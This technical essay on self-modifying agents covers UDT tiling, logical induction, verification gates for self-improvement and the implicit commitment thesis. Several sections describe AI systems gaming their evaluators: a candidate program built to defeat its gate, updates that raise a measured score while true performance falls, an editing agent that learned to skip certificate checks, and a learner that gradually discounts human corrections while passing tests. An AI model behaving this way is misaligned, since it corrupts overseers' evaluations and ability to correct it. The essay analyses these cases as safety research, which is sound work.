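UDT comes in two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table at once, to maximise expected utility by the agent's prior, its probabilities before any observation. UDT 1.0 fills in one entry at a time. On observing o, it takes the action a that maximises

E(u | my policy does a on observing o),

also by the prior.

UDT 1.1 tiles almost by definition. Demski and colleagues assume *policy fairness*, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. For example, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. A self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which modifies nothing, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying, understandably, since one calculation fixes every choice in advance and leaves no later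 decision for the agent to trust.

### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 makes separate decisions and can fail to coordinate them. For example, someone asks the agent to press either a red button or a green one. After it chooses, they erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

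Suppose the agent, when making either choice, gives probability q to pressing red at the other one. Red is then worth 5q dollars and green 10(1 − q), so red is better whenever q is above 2/3. If q is 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green $1. The agent presses red both times and gets $5, which confirms its expectation.

Now suppose that at the first choice the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green again. This is worth $10, so a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

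To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume *policy coordination*. If the agent judges some policy to be at least as good as its actual one, it must also judge each action of that policy to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. The agent with the buttons violates this because it judges "always green" better than "always red" but a single press of green worse than a press of red.

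If policy fairness and policy coordination hold, UDT 1.0 tiles, meaning that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one on observing o. By fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good as the policy itself. By coordination, the effective version's action on observing o is at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the supposition, because the effective version's action modifies nothing.

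In this proof, the agent trusts its decisions because the theorem assumes it believes they are good. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable.

### Faith in joint argmax

Their third theorem is an attempt to derive the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. It covers only rewrites that change a single entry in the table and don't trigger further rewrites. The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule everywhere, but it doesn't need to know which actions the rule will pick.

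The proof compares a rewrite with the best ordinary action. The agent makes one choice now ("here"), and the rewrite would change another choice ("there"). M is the value of the best pair of choices, one here and one there.

1. The rewrite is worth the same as its harmless lookalike here together with the forced action there. This is a finer-grained version of fairness.
2. So it is worth at most M.
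3. Suppose the agent learned only that it will do there whatever belongs to the best pair. It could then expect at least M from its best ordinary action here.
4. The agent is certain that the action that belongs to the best pair is also the one that its rule picks there. This is another coordination assumption.
5. It is certain that it will follow the rule. So line 3 supposes nothing that it didn't already believe, and its best ordinary action is worth at least M.

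Line 3 is the assumption that Demski and colleagues call *faith in joint argmax* (the argmax is the option with the highest value). In symbols, with a ranging over ordinary actions here and b over actions there,

maxₐ E(u | a here, and the best pair's choice there) ≥ maxₐ,ᵦ E(u | a here, b there).

The agent considers specific actions on the right, but on the left it knows its other action only by description, as the output of a calculation it hasn't yet done.

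This improves on the earlier theorems because the agent reasons about its decision rule and doesn't need to predict its actions. But the agent must value an action it hasn't yet found as highly as if it had. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. An agent with ordinary doubts about its own arithmetic doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose it values "green both times" at $10, but "green now, and whatever I work out later" at only $9.50, because it might slip up later. It will then pay up to 50 cents to fix its second press in advance. The theorem therefore excludes the kind of agent whose self-trust needs explaining.

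### Letting the error shrink

The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* attempts to do without omniscience by letting the left side of the inequality fall short by some amount ε. Because the proof uses the assumption only once, the shortfall does not grow, and the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε. The agent with the buttons has a shortfall of 50 cents, so it prefers a rewrite by at most 50 cents.

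In the next part of the draft, the agent faces the same pair of choices every round and learns from experience what each pair is worth. The draft builds on a theory of bounded rationality by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer to argue that the shortfall, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. Under further conditions, the errors in lines 4 and 5 of the proof also tend to zero on average.

A guarantee that the average shortfall tends to zero is weak if a single rewrite may change the agent's values irreversibly. An agent with a shortfall of $5 on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero on all others, meets that guarantee but may still prefer to rewrite itself on each of those rounds. The proof also assumes coherence conditions on the agent's beliefs that Demski and colleagues had only conjectured would be sufficient.

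The draft also requires a decision problem in which the agent's choice here is not evidence about its choice there. It offers two ways to drop this condition. The agent can instead check that its preferred action here is best whatever it does there, but it may then settle into a stable pattern that isn't the best available. Or it can commit to trying every pair of choices infinitely often, at a rate that falls to zero. This removes the remaining conditions on what the pairs are worth, but it relies on the agent to keep exploring. The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues have a motive to remove this habit, because on any particular round the agent would do better to skip exploring, even though the average loss from it falls to zero.

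### Probabilities that describe themselves

The later tiling proof uses nested expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities. Armstrong's observation about probabilistic reasoning suggests this is possible, but someone has to show that such probabilities exist.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz did so in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft from 2013. They add a symbol P to the language for the agent's own probability function, and ask for the following reflection scheme, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

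if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not of their exact values, and this lets it avoid the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "P(L) < 1/2". If P(L) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of L, so P(L) would be 1. If P(L) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0. P(L) must therefore be exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that P(L) lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but assigns only a 50% probability to P(L) being below 1/2.

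The proof that such a P exists is a fixed-point argument. For any probability function P that gives probability 1 to the axioms of PA, a *describer* of P is a probability function that also gives probability 1 to those axioms and to every true claim of the form "a < P(φ) < b".

1. Every P has a describer. Interpret the symbol P as the actual function P over the ordinary numbers, and give probability 1 to whatever comes out true.
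2. Any mixture of two describers of P is also a describer of P.
3. If a sequence of functions converges to P, and a sequence of their describers converges too, its limit describes P. This needs the strict inequalities. If a < P(φ) < b, then the functions in the sequence eventually satisfy the same bounds, and their describers are certain of it.
4. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem now applies, and it gives a P that is its own describer.

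This gives the agent accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. It doesn't give it a good reason to rely on them.

### Procrastination returns

Benja Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox still arises under this scheme. A short version of the argument uses an agent that can press a button. It waits if it assigns at least 99% probability to "some later version presses", and otherwise presses. Let qₙ be the probability that P assigns to a press by some version after the nth.

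1. Suppose qₙ is below 0.99 for some n.
2. A press after version n + 1 is also a press after version n, so qₙ₊₁ is no greater than qₙ. It is below 0.99 as well.
3. By the reflection scheme, the agent is certain that qₙ₊₁ is below 0.99. So it is certain that version n + 1 presses.
4. That would be a press after version n, so qₙ is 1, which contradicts line 1.

So every qₙ is at least 0.99, and every version waits. Each version is at least 99% sure that the button will be pressed, but it never is. The argument assumes only that P satisfies the scheme and the ordinary laws of probability, so choosing a different fixed point doesn't help. An agent that discounts future utility may still press the button promptly, but only because it discounts.

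### Self-trust in logical induction

No program can compute the P of the reflection scheme, or any coherent probability function that is certain of PA. If one could, another program could use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, choosing either each sentence or its negation. At each step, it would approximate the joint probability of each option with everything chosen so far, until one of the two was shown to be positive, and choose that option. The result would be a complete, consistent and decidable extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

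In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced logical induction, a weaker standard than full coherence. Each day, a program sets prices between 0 and 1 for finitely many sentences, while a separate process proves more and more theorems. The price of a sentence is the agent's probability for it on that day. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The prices may be incoherent on a given day, but they become coherent in the limit.

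Self-trust is a theorem in this framework. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be sentences that a program can write down quickly, and let f(n) be some later day than n. Then, for large n,

Eₙ[φₙ · J] is at least about p · Eₙ[J],

where Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day n, φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and J is 1 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is clearly above p. Roughly, if the agent on day n supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above p, it gives φₙ a probability of at least p already. A trader enforces this. If the agent kept valuing such sentences at less than p, the trader could buy them on day n and sell them on day f(n) for more.

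J rises continuously from 0 to 1 just above p, instead of jumping at p. It has to do so because of the liar sentence L. An agent that supposed that its probability for L was at least 1/2 would have to conclude that L is false.

A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs follows from a condition that doesn't mention trust. None of the tiling theorems for UDT 1.0 achieves this. But the theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound the error on any particular day, including the day on which the agent considers a rewrite. It also covers only later states of the same program. A successor with different code might not be a logical inductor, and the agent would need some other reason to trust it.

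The button problem also arises here. Suppose version n runs on day n. It waits if the price of "some version after n presses" is at least 0.99, and presses otherwise. If infinitely many versions pressed, this sentence would be true for every n, and provable in PA by tracing the program's run to the next press. A logical inductor learns to give prices close to 1 to any sequence of theorems that can be written down quickly, so the price would eventually stay above 0.99 and the pressing would stop. Therefore only finitely many versions press, and from some day on every version waits with at least 99% confidence that a later one will press. The self-trust theorem doesn't rule this out, because it relates each day to a definite later day, and "some later version" doesn't specify a day.

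Demski and colleagues see further problems with combining logical induction and UDT. An updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. The agent also has to treat its own beliefs as an observation. Each day it prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished fix adds rules for these long sentences, so that each day's new prices count as an observation. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent could obey these rules by being certain that its prices will never change.

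### What a utility function specifies

A utility function can be a very short program, such as one that always returns 1. The policies an agent can install also have finite descriptions. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's actions can't cover all possible policies, because there are too many. Their agents instead choose from a set of policy names, such as computer programs, which leaves some policies without a name.

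But having the program for an agent's utility function isn't enough for an outsider to predict what the agent will do. Any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that returns 1 whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. So we learn very little from knowing that an agent preserves its utility function unless we also know which function it is. Even then, it can be impossible to work out which action is best. Suppose a function gives one action 1 if program p never halts and 0 if it does, and gives the other action 0.5. Anyone who could find the better action for every p could solve the halting problem.

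Discounting makes the check easier but weakens what it guarantees. Suppose a successor plays the best chess moves until p halts and then throws every game. It is exactly optimal only if p never halts. But with γ at 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so an outsider who only needs to know that the successor is within 0.01 of optimal can stop checking there. After the same 66 steps, the bound of Tětek and colleagues allows an agent with that tolerance to lose everything.

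The agent's beliefs about mathematics still need a specification. A logical inductor over PA has one, since it is a program, and it can know which program it is. If PA is sound, the sentences whose prices converge to 1 are exactly the theorems of PA, and the price of Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. As n grows, the agent becomes nearly certain on day n that no proof of a contradiction in PA has fewer than, say, 2ⁿ symbols, but it never becomes certain that no such proof exists at any length.

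An agent can have a complete list of what it ends up certain of and recognise the list as its own, and its endorsement of the list is a matter of degree. Acting on a 97% probability of Con(PA) is sensible for an agent that maximises expected utility, but the framework doesn't supply a reason for choosing 97%. Two logical inductors over PA can settle on different prices for Con(PA), because the limiting price depends on details such as how much money the algorithm gives to each trader, and nothing in PA favours one price over another.

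## The view that each change need only be checked within limits

An agent deciding whether to install a faster search routine needs to know whether the new program is better than the old one, and it doesn't need an opinion about Con(PA) to judge that. Perhaps nobody has to write down or endorse the agent's whole commitment set, as long as a reliable gate checks each change before the agent makes it. Software engineers work this way when they run tests on every patch.

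How reliable a gate can be depends on what it must guarantee and how much time it has. *The Self-Improvement Problem* gives every program p a score J(p). A candidate q is an improvement on the current program p if J(q) > J(p). The gate is a program V that takes p and q and always halts with a verdict. As before, V is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. The difficulty is in achieving both.

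### The candidate that is good if rejected

Let J(p) be 1 if p, run on input 0, halts and outputs 1, and let it be 0 otherwise. Let the current program p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that runs V on p and q itself, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. This program is the counterpart of the earlier one that deletes the log exactly when the gate accepts it. If V accepts q, then q is not an improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q is an improvement, so V is not complete.

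The same argument works for any score that meets two conditions. The score must depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and two computable behaviours must score differently. The candidate program then adopts the lower-scoring behaviour if the gate accepts the program and the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it. Expected reward in some environment can meet these conditions. Source code length does not, and a gate can easily check whether a new program is shorter.

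Rice's theorem (1953), the classical result behind this, states that no program can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof uses one program that has the property and one that lacks it. A third program runs the supposed decider on its own code, then imitates whichever of the two makes the decider wrong. Once we fix p, "better than p" is such a property, so the gate theorem is close to a special case of Rice's, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges. The gate theorem's proof has the advantage of supplying an explicit candidate that games its evaluator.

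Dropping the requirement to judge every candidate doesn't help. Suppose a searcher receives p and the code of a proposer, a program that generates an endless list of candidates. The searcher must always halt, may return only improvements on p, and must return one if the list contains any. Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply, because the searcher can leave most candidates unjudged. But some proposer lists a program q first and then only copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on p and this same proposer. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. Otherwise, q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher has missed it.

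Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. Suppose it halts however the coins land, and its verdict on each candidate is wrong with probability at most 1/3. Then the number of coins it can toss on any given candidate is limited. An ordinary program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, which can't exist.

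Designers could also keep the gate's code secret. A proposer that doesn't know the code can't deliberately build the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. If the gate has a memory, some candidate still defeats it in each state of that memory. The theorems are about programs, so they don't cover a gate that consults a person, but they also give no reason to think the person would judge better.

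### Checking within a budget

The gate can recover both guarantees if it scores programs only on what they do within T steps. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gate considers at most B proposals and gives the proposer a fixed number of steps to produce each one. It can then run the current program and every candidate for T steps and return the first candidate with a higher J_T than the current program. This procedure always halts, returns only improvements in J_T, and finds an improvement if the proposer produces one within these limits.

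The self-referential candidate q now fails because it is too slow. It has to run the gate before it can output an answer, and the gate itself runs q for T steps. So q can't finish within T steps, its bounded score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. If q is allowed to keep running, it eventually computes that the gate rejected it and outputs 1. It is therefore an improvement by the original score J that the bounded gate misses.

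The limits can change from one version to the next. For example, a gate can allow each new version twice as long as the last, provided it can compute the limit before it starts checking. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also extends the result from scores on a single input to an agent that interacts with an environment for a fixed number of steps, with finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on computation per step, and computable rational probabilities and rewards. In principle, the gate can then calculate the expected reward exactly, but an environment with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps has up to 10²⁰ histories to add up. If the rewards are arbitrary computable real numbers, the gate can't always determine whether two scores are equal, but it can still accept only candidates whose estimated advantage exceeds a known margin.

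### A score that rises while performance falls

A gate that is right about the bounded score at every step can still approve a long decline in the true one. Take ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and give a program one point for each correct answer. The measured score counts only answers that arrive within T steps, while the true score counts correct answers however long they take. Version i of the agent behaves as follows:

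- it answers tasks 0 to i − 1 correctly at once;
- it answers the last i tasks wrongly;
- it answers the tasks in between correctly, but only after T + 1 steps of idling.

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
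| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and the measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. Each update speeds up one answer and ruins another that the gate never checked. This happens even though nobody is trying to get bad updates past the gate and none of the programs refers to itself.

Requiring every update to solve all the tasks its predecessor solved would not prevent this. Version 0 solves nothing within the gate's time limit, and each later version still solves everything the previous one solved within that limit. A longer limit would expose the loss at once, so *The Self-Improvement Problem* suggests testing with a short limit each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. A proposer that adapts to this schedule could still hide losses that appear only beyond the longer limit, and how fast those losses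 could grow is an open question.

Something similar happens in practice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems built on language models that revise their own prompts, tools and code. It cites a study in which the scores used to accept updates rose while externally judged correctness fell. Code reviews written by a model became more favourable as the code got worse.

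### Gates that demand a proof

A gate that requires a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, needs no time limit on the candidate and is sound if its proof system is. Even the candidate that flips its behaviour causes no problem. Suppose q runs the gate on itself with a particular proof attached, then outputs 1 if the gate rejects it and 0, the bad output, if the gate accepts it. A sound gate rejects it, because accepting would make q output 0. So q outputs 1, and the gate will accept q when given a longer proof that traces this run.

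But the gate misses infinitely many improvements. Let q be a program that outputs 1 on input 0. By the first score, q is an improvement on p exactly when p never outputs 1. A program can list every p for which the gate would accept some proof that q is better. If this list left out only finitely many of the programs that never output 1, we could add them by hand to complete it. We could then take any program p and run it alongside the listing program until either p output 1 or p appeared on the list. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

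With this score, the gate misses some improvements, always because nobody can prove that the old program will never output 1. If the new program outputs 1, a trace of its run proves that it does. With a more demanding score, such as whether a program answers every request, there may also be no proof that the new program works.

### Tests in place of proofs

People can rarely prove that a change to a real coding agent will help, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents that all use the same fixed language model. In each round it picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the result on programming problems. A new agent that still works joins the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later rewrite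 might build on it.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes such systems as improving on benchmarks without having to prove anything. The archive gives some protection because a bad rewrite doesn't erase the previous version. But someone still has to notice that the rewrite was bad, and the system's only evidence is its benchmark scores.

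Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on a related system, Hyperagents, in which one program edits both the agent that does the tasks and its own editing procedure. The experimenters slipped in benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The editing program responded by instructing the agent to skip the check that a website is genuine, a shortcut the benchmark rewarded. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

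Better tests catch more changes in an agent's behaviour but still miss many. One method in the survey automatically searches for small, effective test suites. On one coding agent, its suites rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, while the project's own tests rejected 25.3%. The method's suites also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that didn't change it.

Small error rates also add up. A gate with an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting each of 100 harmful updates will accept at least one about 63% of the time. Some of the gates that Pu and colleagues review therefore divide a total error allowance among the updates. A designer could allow 2.5% for the first update and halve the allowance for each one after it, so the total never exceeds 5%. Later updates then need much stronger evidence, and the calculation still assumes that the tests measure the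 right thing.

A monitor called SAHOO shows why that assumption matters. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a language model repeatedly revise its answers to 189 tasks, and tracked how far the answers drifted in meaning, wording and form. On the 63 tasks about truthfulness, average drift stayed below the alarm threshold, yet the answers broke the rules 170 times, mostly by making things up. (The results need some caution, because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%.)

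### Two gates and a learning guarantee

Wang and colleagues identify conditions under which tests on a sample can justify a change. Their agent learns to make predictions from examples and can rewrite how it learns. At any time it chooses its predictor from some family, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane into "yes" and "no" sides. The VC dimension measures a family's capacity. It is the largest number of examples, suitably placed, that the family can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane. A family with unlimited capacity can fit samples of any size whatever their labels, so a good fit is weak evidence of accuracy on new examples.

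Their main theorem is about learning guarantees that hold whatever process generates the data. The agent keeps such a guarantee if and only if a single finite number bounds the capacity of every family its rules allow it to reach. Requiring proof that each change is an improvement doesn't ensure this bound. Suppose the agent makes any change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility, and its utility includes a bonus for capacity, however small. If it can always expand its family while still fitting its data, it can prove that each expansion is an improvement, and it will eventually lose the guarantee.

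To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The agent accepts a new predictor only if

- its error on a separate validation sample is lower than the old predictor's by at least 2ε + τ;
- it belongs to a family, fixed before anyone looks at the validation sample, whose VC dimension is at most K.

The margin τ is the improvement the designer wants from each change. The number ε is large enough that, with high probability, every predictor in the capped family has a validation error within ε of its true error. At worst, the sample makes the old predictor look worse by ε and the new one look better by ε, and the true error still falls by at least τ.

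Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. A change must lower the validation error by at least 5 points. If the first predictor is wrong 40% of the time and the best one in the family 10%, the agent can accept at most 30 changes. It can use the same validation sample for all of them because ε applies to every predictor in the family at once. The chance of a mistake therefore doesn't grow with the number of changes, unlike in the example with 100 harmful updates. The agent needs a higher cap to improve beyond the best predictor in the family, and it needs more data to keep the guarantee under that cap.

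Wang and colleagues also state a guarantee about where the agent ends up. With m training examples, and a probability of at most δ that the training sample is misleading, the final predictor's true error exceeds the lowest in the capped family by at most about

√((K + log(1/δ)) / m),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The gates alone can't ensure this, because they only turn proposals down. If no good proposal ever arrives, the agent keeps its first predictor, however bad it is. The guarantee also needs the final predictor to have close to the lowest training error in the whole capped family.

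Neither guarantee would hold in the ten-task example or the Hyperagents experiment. The theorems assume that the validation sample measures the error that matters and comes from the same source as the cases the agent will meet later. A time limit that hides correct answers violates the first assumption, and a poisoned benchmark violates the second.

It is also unclear how much the cap matters for large neural networks, which often generalise well even though their capacity is far too high for bounds like these. Wang and colleagues reply that an agent which expands its capacity over hundreds of changes accumulates risk that a single large network does not. In their simulation, an agent without the cap ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the agent with two gates. This result fits their argument but is weak evidence about systems of a very different size.

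Both gates examine a predictor as it is now. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a gate should also check whether people can still correct the agent afterwards. They imagine a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but gives corrections a little less weight with each rewrite. Its test results stay good, or even improve, until corrections no longer have any effect. One check they propose is to give the agent a batch of corrections and measure how much it changes in response. This would catch a kind of damage that tests of present behaviour miss, but it is another bounded test, and the agent could learn to pass it.

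### Must a certifiable agent stop changing?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. He argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. On his account, such a system is no longer general, so no AI system can be both general and persistently certifiable as safe.

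His argument uses a fixed rule that turns every program into its successor, and a safety property that depends only on what a program computes. He assumes that programs that compute the same thing have successors that compute the same thing, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

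Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will have a safe successor. This does not follow, as his own example shows. He counts a program as safe if it gives an output for every input, and his rule produces a successor that gives an output for no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always correct. The only difficulty was deciding whether the present program is safe, which we have assumed we know.

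The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program answers input 0 with the code of some program p. Its successor gives the same answers, except that on input n it first runs p for n steps and hangs if p has halted. A safe program then has a safe successor exactly when p never halts, and no algorithm can decide this for every p.

Even under a rule like this, a particular agent can change forever and still have a lasting certificate. Suppose p is an obvious endless loop, the first agent gives a constant answer, and each successor also adds 1 to the answers on all inputs except 0. PA proves that every later version answers every input, although no two versions compute the same function. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly judges every possible agent, but the designers of this agent may need only a proof about it, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

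The rest of the argument relies on similarly broad assumptions. Gumbau Mezquita considers the objection that real computers are finite, so a gate could check every state they can reach. He answers with Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no program can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. But this theorem covers structures of every finite size. He accepts that exhaustive checking would eventually give an answer for a machine with a fixed amount of memory, though it might take impossibly long.

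He also proves that any verifier that tests a program on only finitely many inputs will approve some program that misbehaves on other inputs. This is a serious problem for testing, but a gate can also inspect the code or check a proof. Proof checking also answers his claim that only a general AI system could adequately supervise another one. A short proof checker can verify a proof about a program far more complex than itself, though someone or something must supply the proof.

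Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the changes a system may make can take it outside his theorem, though this makes the system somewhat less able to improve. One such restriction is to accept only successors that come with a proof of safety. If the first version is safe and the proof system is sound, every later version is safe too, and the agent can keep changing indefinitely. The only safe changes it misses are those that nobody can prove safe. Certifying every change therefore conflicts with accepting every safe one, which is again the conflict between soundness and completeness.

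This guarantee depends on the same gate checking every later change. If the agent can also rewrite the gate, the proof has to cover everything the new gate will accept. When the new gate relies on proofs in the same system, the agent runs into the Löbian obstacle. Pu and colleagues mention several designs in which the agent cannot change the test for accepting updates. If that test is a proof gate, the agent can rewrite everything else about itself, but only someone outside it can switch the gate to a stronger proof system.

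## Does accepting principles commit an agent to their soundness?

An agent with a fixed proof gate can rewrite everything else about itself and still use one finite list of principles forever. If it accepts PA, never takes a reflection step and has no obligation to take one, its commitments are just the theorems of PA. A program can list them, and the conflict between listing, recognition and endorsement never arises. The view that no finite list is enough and the view that one rule generates all the commitments both assume that such an agent has commitments beyond these theorems.

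The view that accepting principles commits an agent to their soundness is called the implicit commitment thesis. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) quotes Walter Dean's formulation, on which anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to various statements expressible in its language but independent of its axioms. The usual example is Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

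Halbach, who now suspects that the thesis is false, wrote in 2011 that many logicians find it odd, if not incoherent, to accept a theory without believing that it is consistent. An agent seems to have missed something about its own situation if it installs any program PA proves safe but has no opinion on whether PA is inconsistent and therefore proves *every* program safe.

One argument for the commitment is that PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so every theorem is true. But Brauer points out that this makes the commitment an explicit consequence of PA plus a theory of truth, and we then need to know why the agent must accept the theory of truth. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, asks whether arguments of this kind can improve anyone's epistemic position. An agent that seriously doubted PA's consistency would presumably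 doubt one of the premises too.

Brauer's own argument uses mathematical certainty instead of truth, where being certain means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose an agent is certain of PA's axioms but not of "if PA proves φ, then φ".

1. There is then a mathematically plausible scenario in which PA proves φ but φ fails.
2. In no plausible scenario do the axioms all hold while something provable from them fails.
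3. So some axiom fails in this scenario, and the agent was not certain of the axioms after all.

Line 2 is open to an objection. If PA is consistent, some nonstandard models satisfy all its axioms and also satisfy "PA proves 0 = 1". Brauer can reply that this isn't a plausible scenario, since nobody could ever write such a proof down. I think most mathematicians would agree, but the reply relies on an understanding of "finite proof" that PA's axioms don't provide.

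### Two axioms about commitment

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, treat commitment itself as something to axiomatise. They make two assumptions, both stated using a very weak theory of arithmetic:

- Invariance: suppose a fast program converts every proof in theory S into a proof of the same sentence in theory T, and the weak theory proves that it does. Then accepting T brings every commitment that accepting S brings.
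- Reflection: suppose the weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then accepting T commits the agent to "φ(x) for every x".

Neither mentions soundness or consistency. Yet together they commit anyone who accepts PA to uniform reflection for PA:

1. Choose a formula φ. Let PA′ be PA with an extra axiom for each pair of numbers d and n: "if d codes a PA-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".
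2. PA already proves each extra axiom. If d does code a PA-proof of φ(n), then PA proves φ(n). If it doesn't, PA confirms this by computation, and the "if" part is false.
3. A fast program can produce these proofs, and the weak theory can verify that it always works. By Invariance, accepting PA brings every commitment that accepting PA′ brings.
4. The weak theory also proves that all the extra sentences are axioms of PA′. By Reflection, accepting PA′ commits the agent to "for all d and n, if d codes a PA-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)".
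5. This is uniform reflection for φ. By line 3, accepting PA brings the same commitment.

If φ(n) is 0 = 1, the result is Con(PA).

Each assumption is weak by itself. An agent committed only to the theorems of its theory satisfies Invariance. Reflection alone yields nothing new for PA with its usual axioms, or for any other theory (above a modest minimum) whose axioms all come from a single template. The axioms of PA′ don't have this form. Łełyk and Nicolai also show that one round of uniform reflection satisfies both assumptions, so the argument can't establish anything stronger without a further premise. They then study what happens when commitments generate further commitments.

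A sceptic should reject Invariance. Reflection is plausible when an agent deliberately adopts an infinite list of axioms, because it presumably has one reason that covers the whole list. It has no such reason for the extra axioms of PA′. It accepts each of them because of a separate calculation, and Invariance lets it treat them as if it had adopted them all at once. Together, Reflection and Invariance take the agent from "PA proves each instance" to "every instance holds". By Feferman's result, allowing such steps over PA is equivalent to uniform reflection, so someone who doubts the conclusion has good reason to doubt the combination.

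If we reject Invariance, a self-modifying agent that stores useful theorems as axioms to save time may change its commitments, even though its theorems provably stay the same. The agent can avoid this by labelling the stored sentences as theorems, but it then has to remember which principles it adopted for a reason and which it merely derived.

### Accepting a theory and stopping there

Dean objects that some people seem reasonable in accepting a theory while declining the reflection step. He calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements its axioms don't prove. Colclough (2024) observes in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* that this definition comes very close to contradicting the thesis. The objection therefore depends almost entirely on whether the examples are coherent.

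On William Tait's account, a finitist accepts only what she can justify by operations on finite sequences of objects, which he argues amounts to primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved that adding uniform reflection to elementary arithmetic, a theory weaker than PRA, gives the whole induction schema of Peano arithmetic. A finitist who accepted uniform reflection would therefore have to accept functions that she has no finitist way to define.

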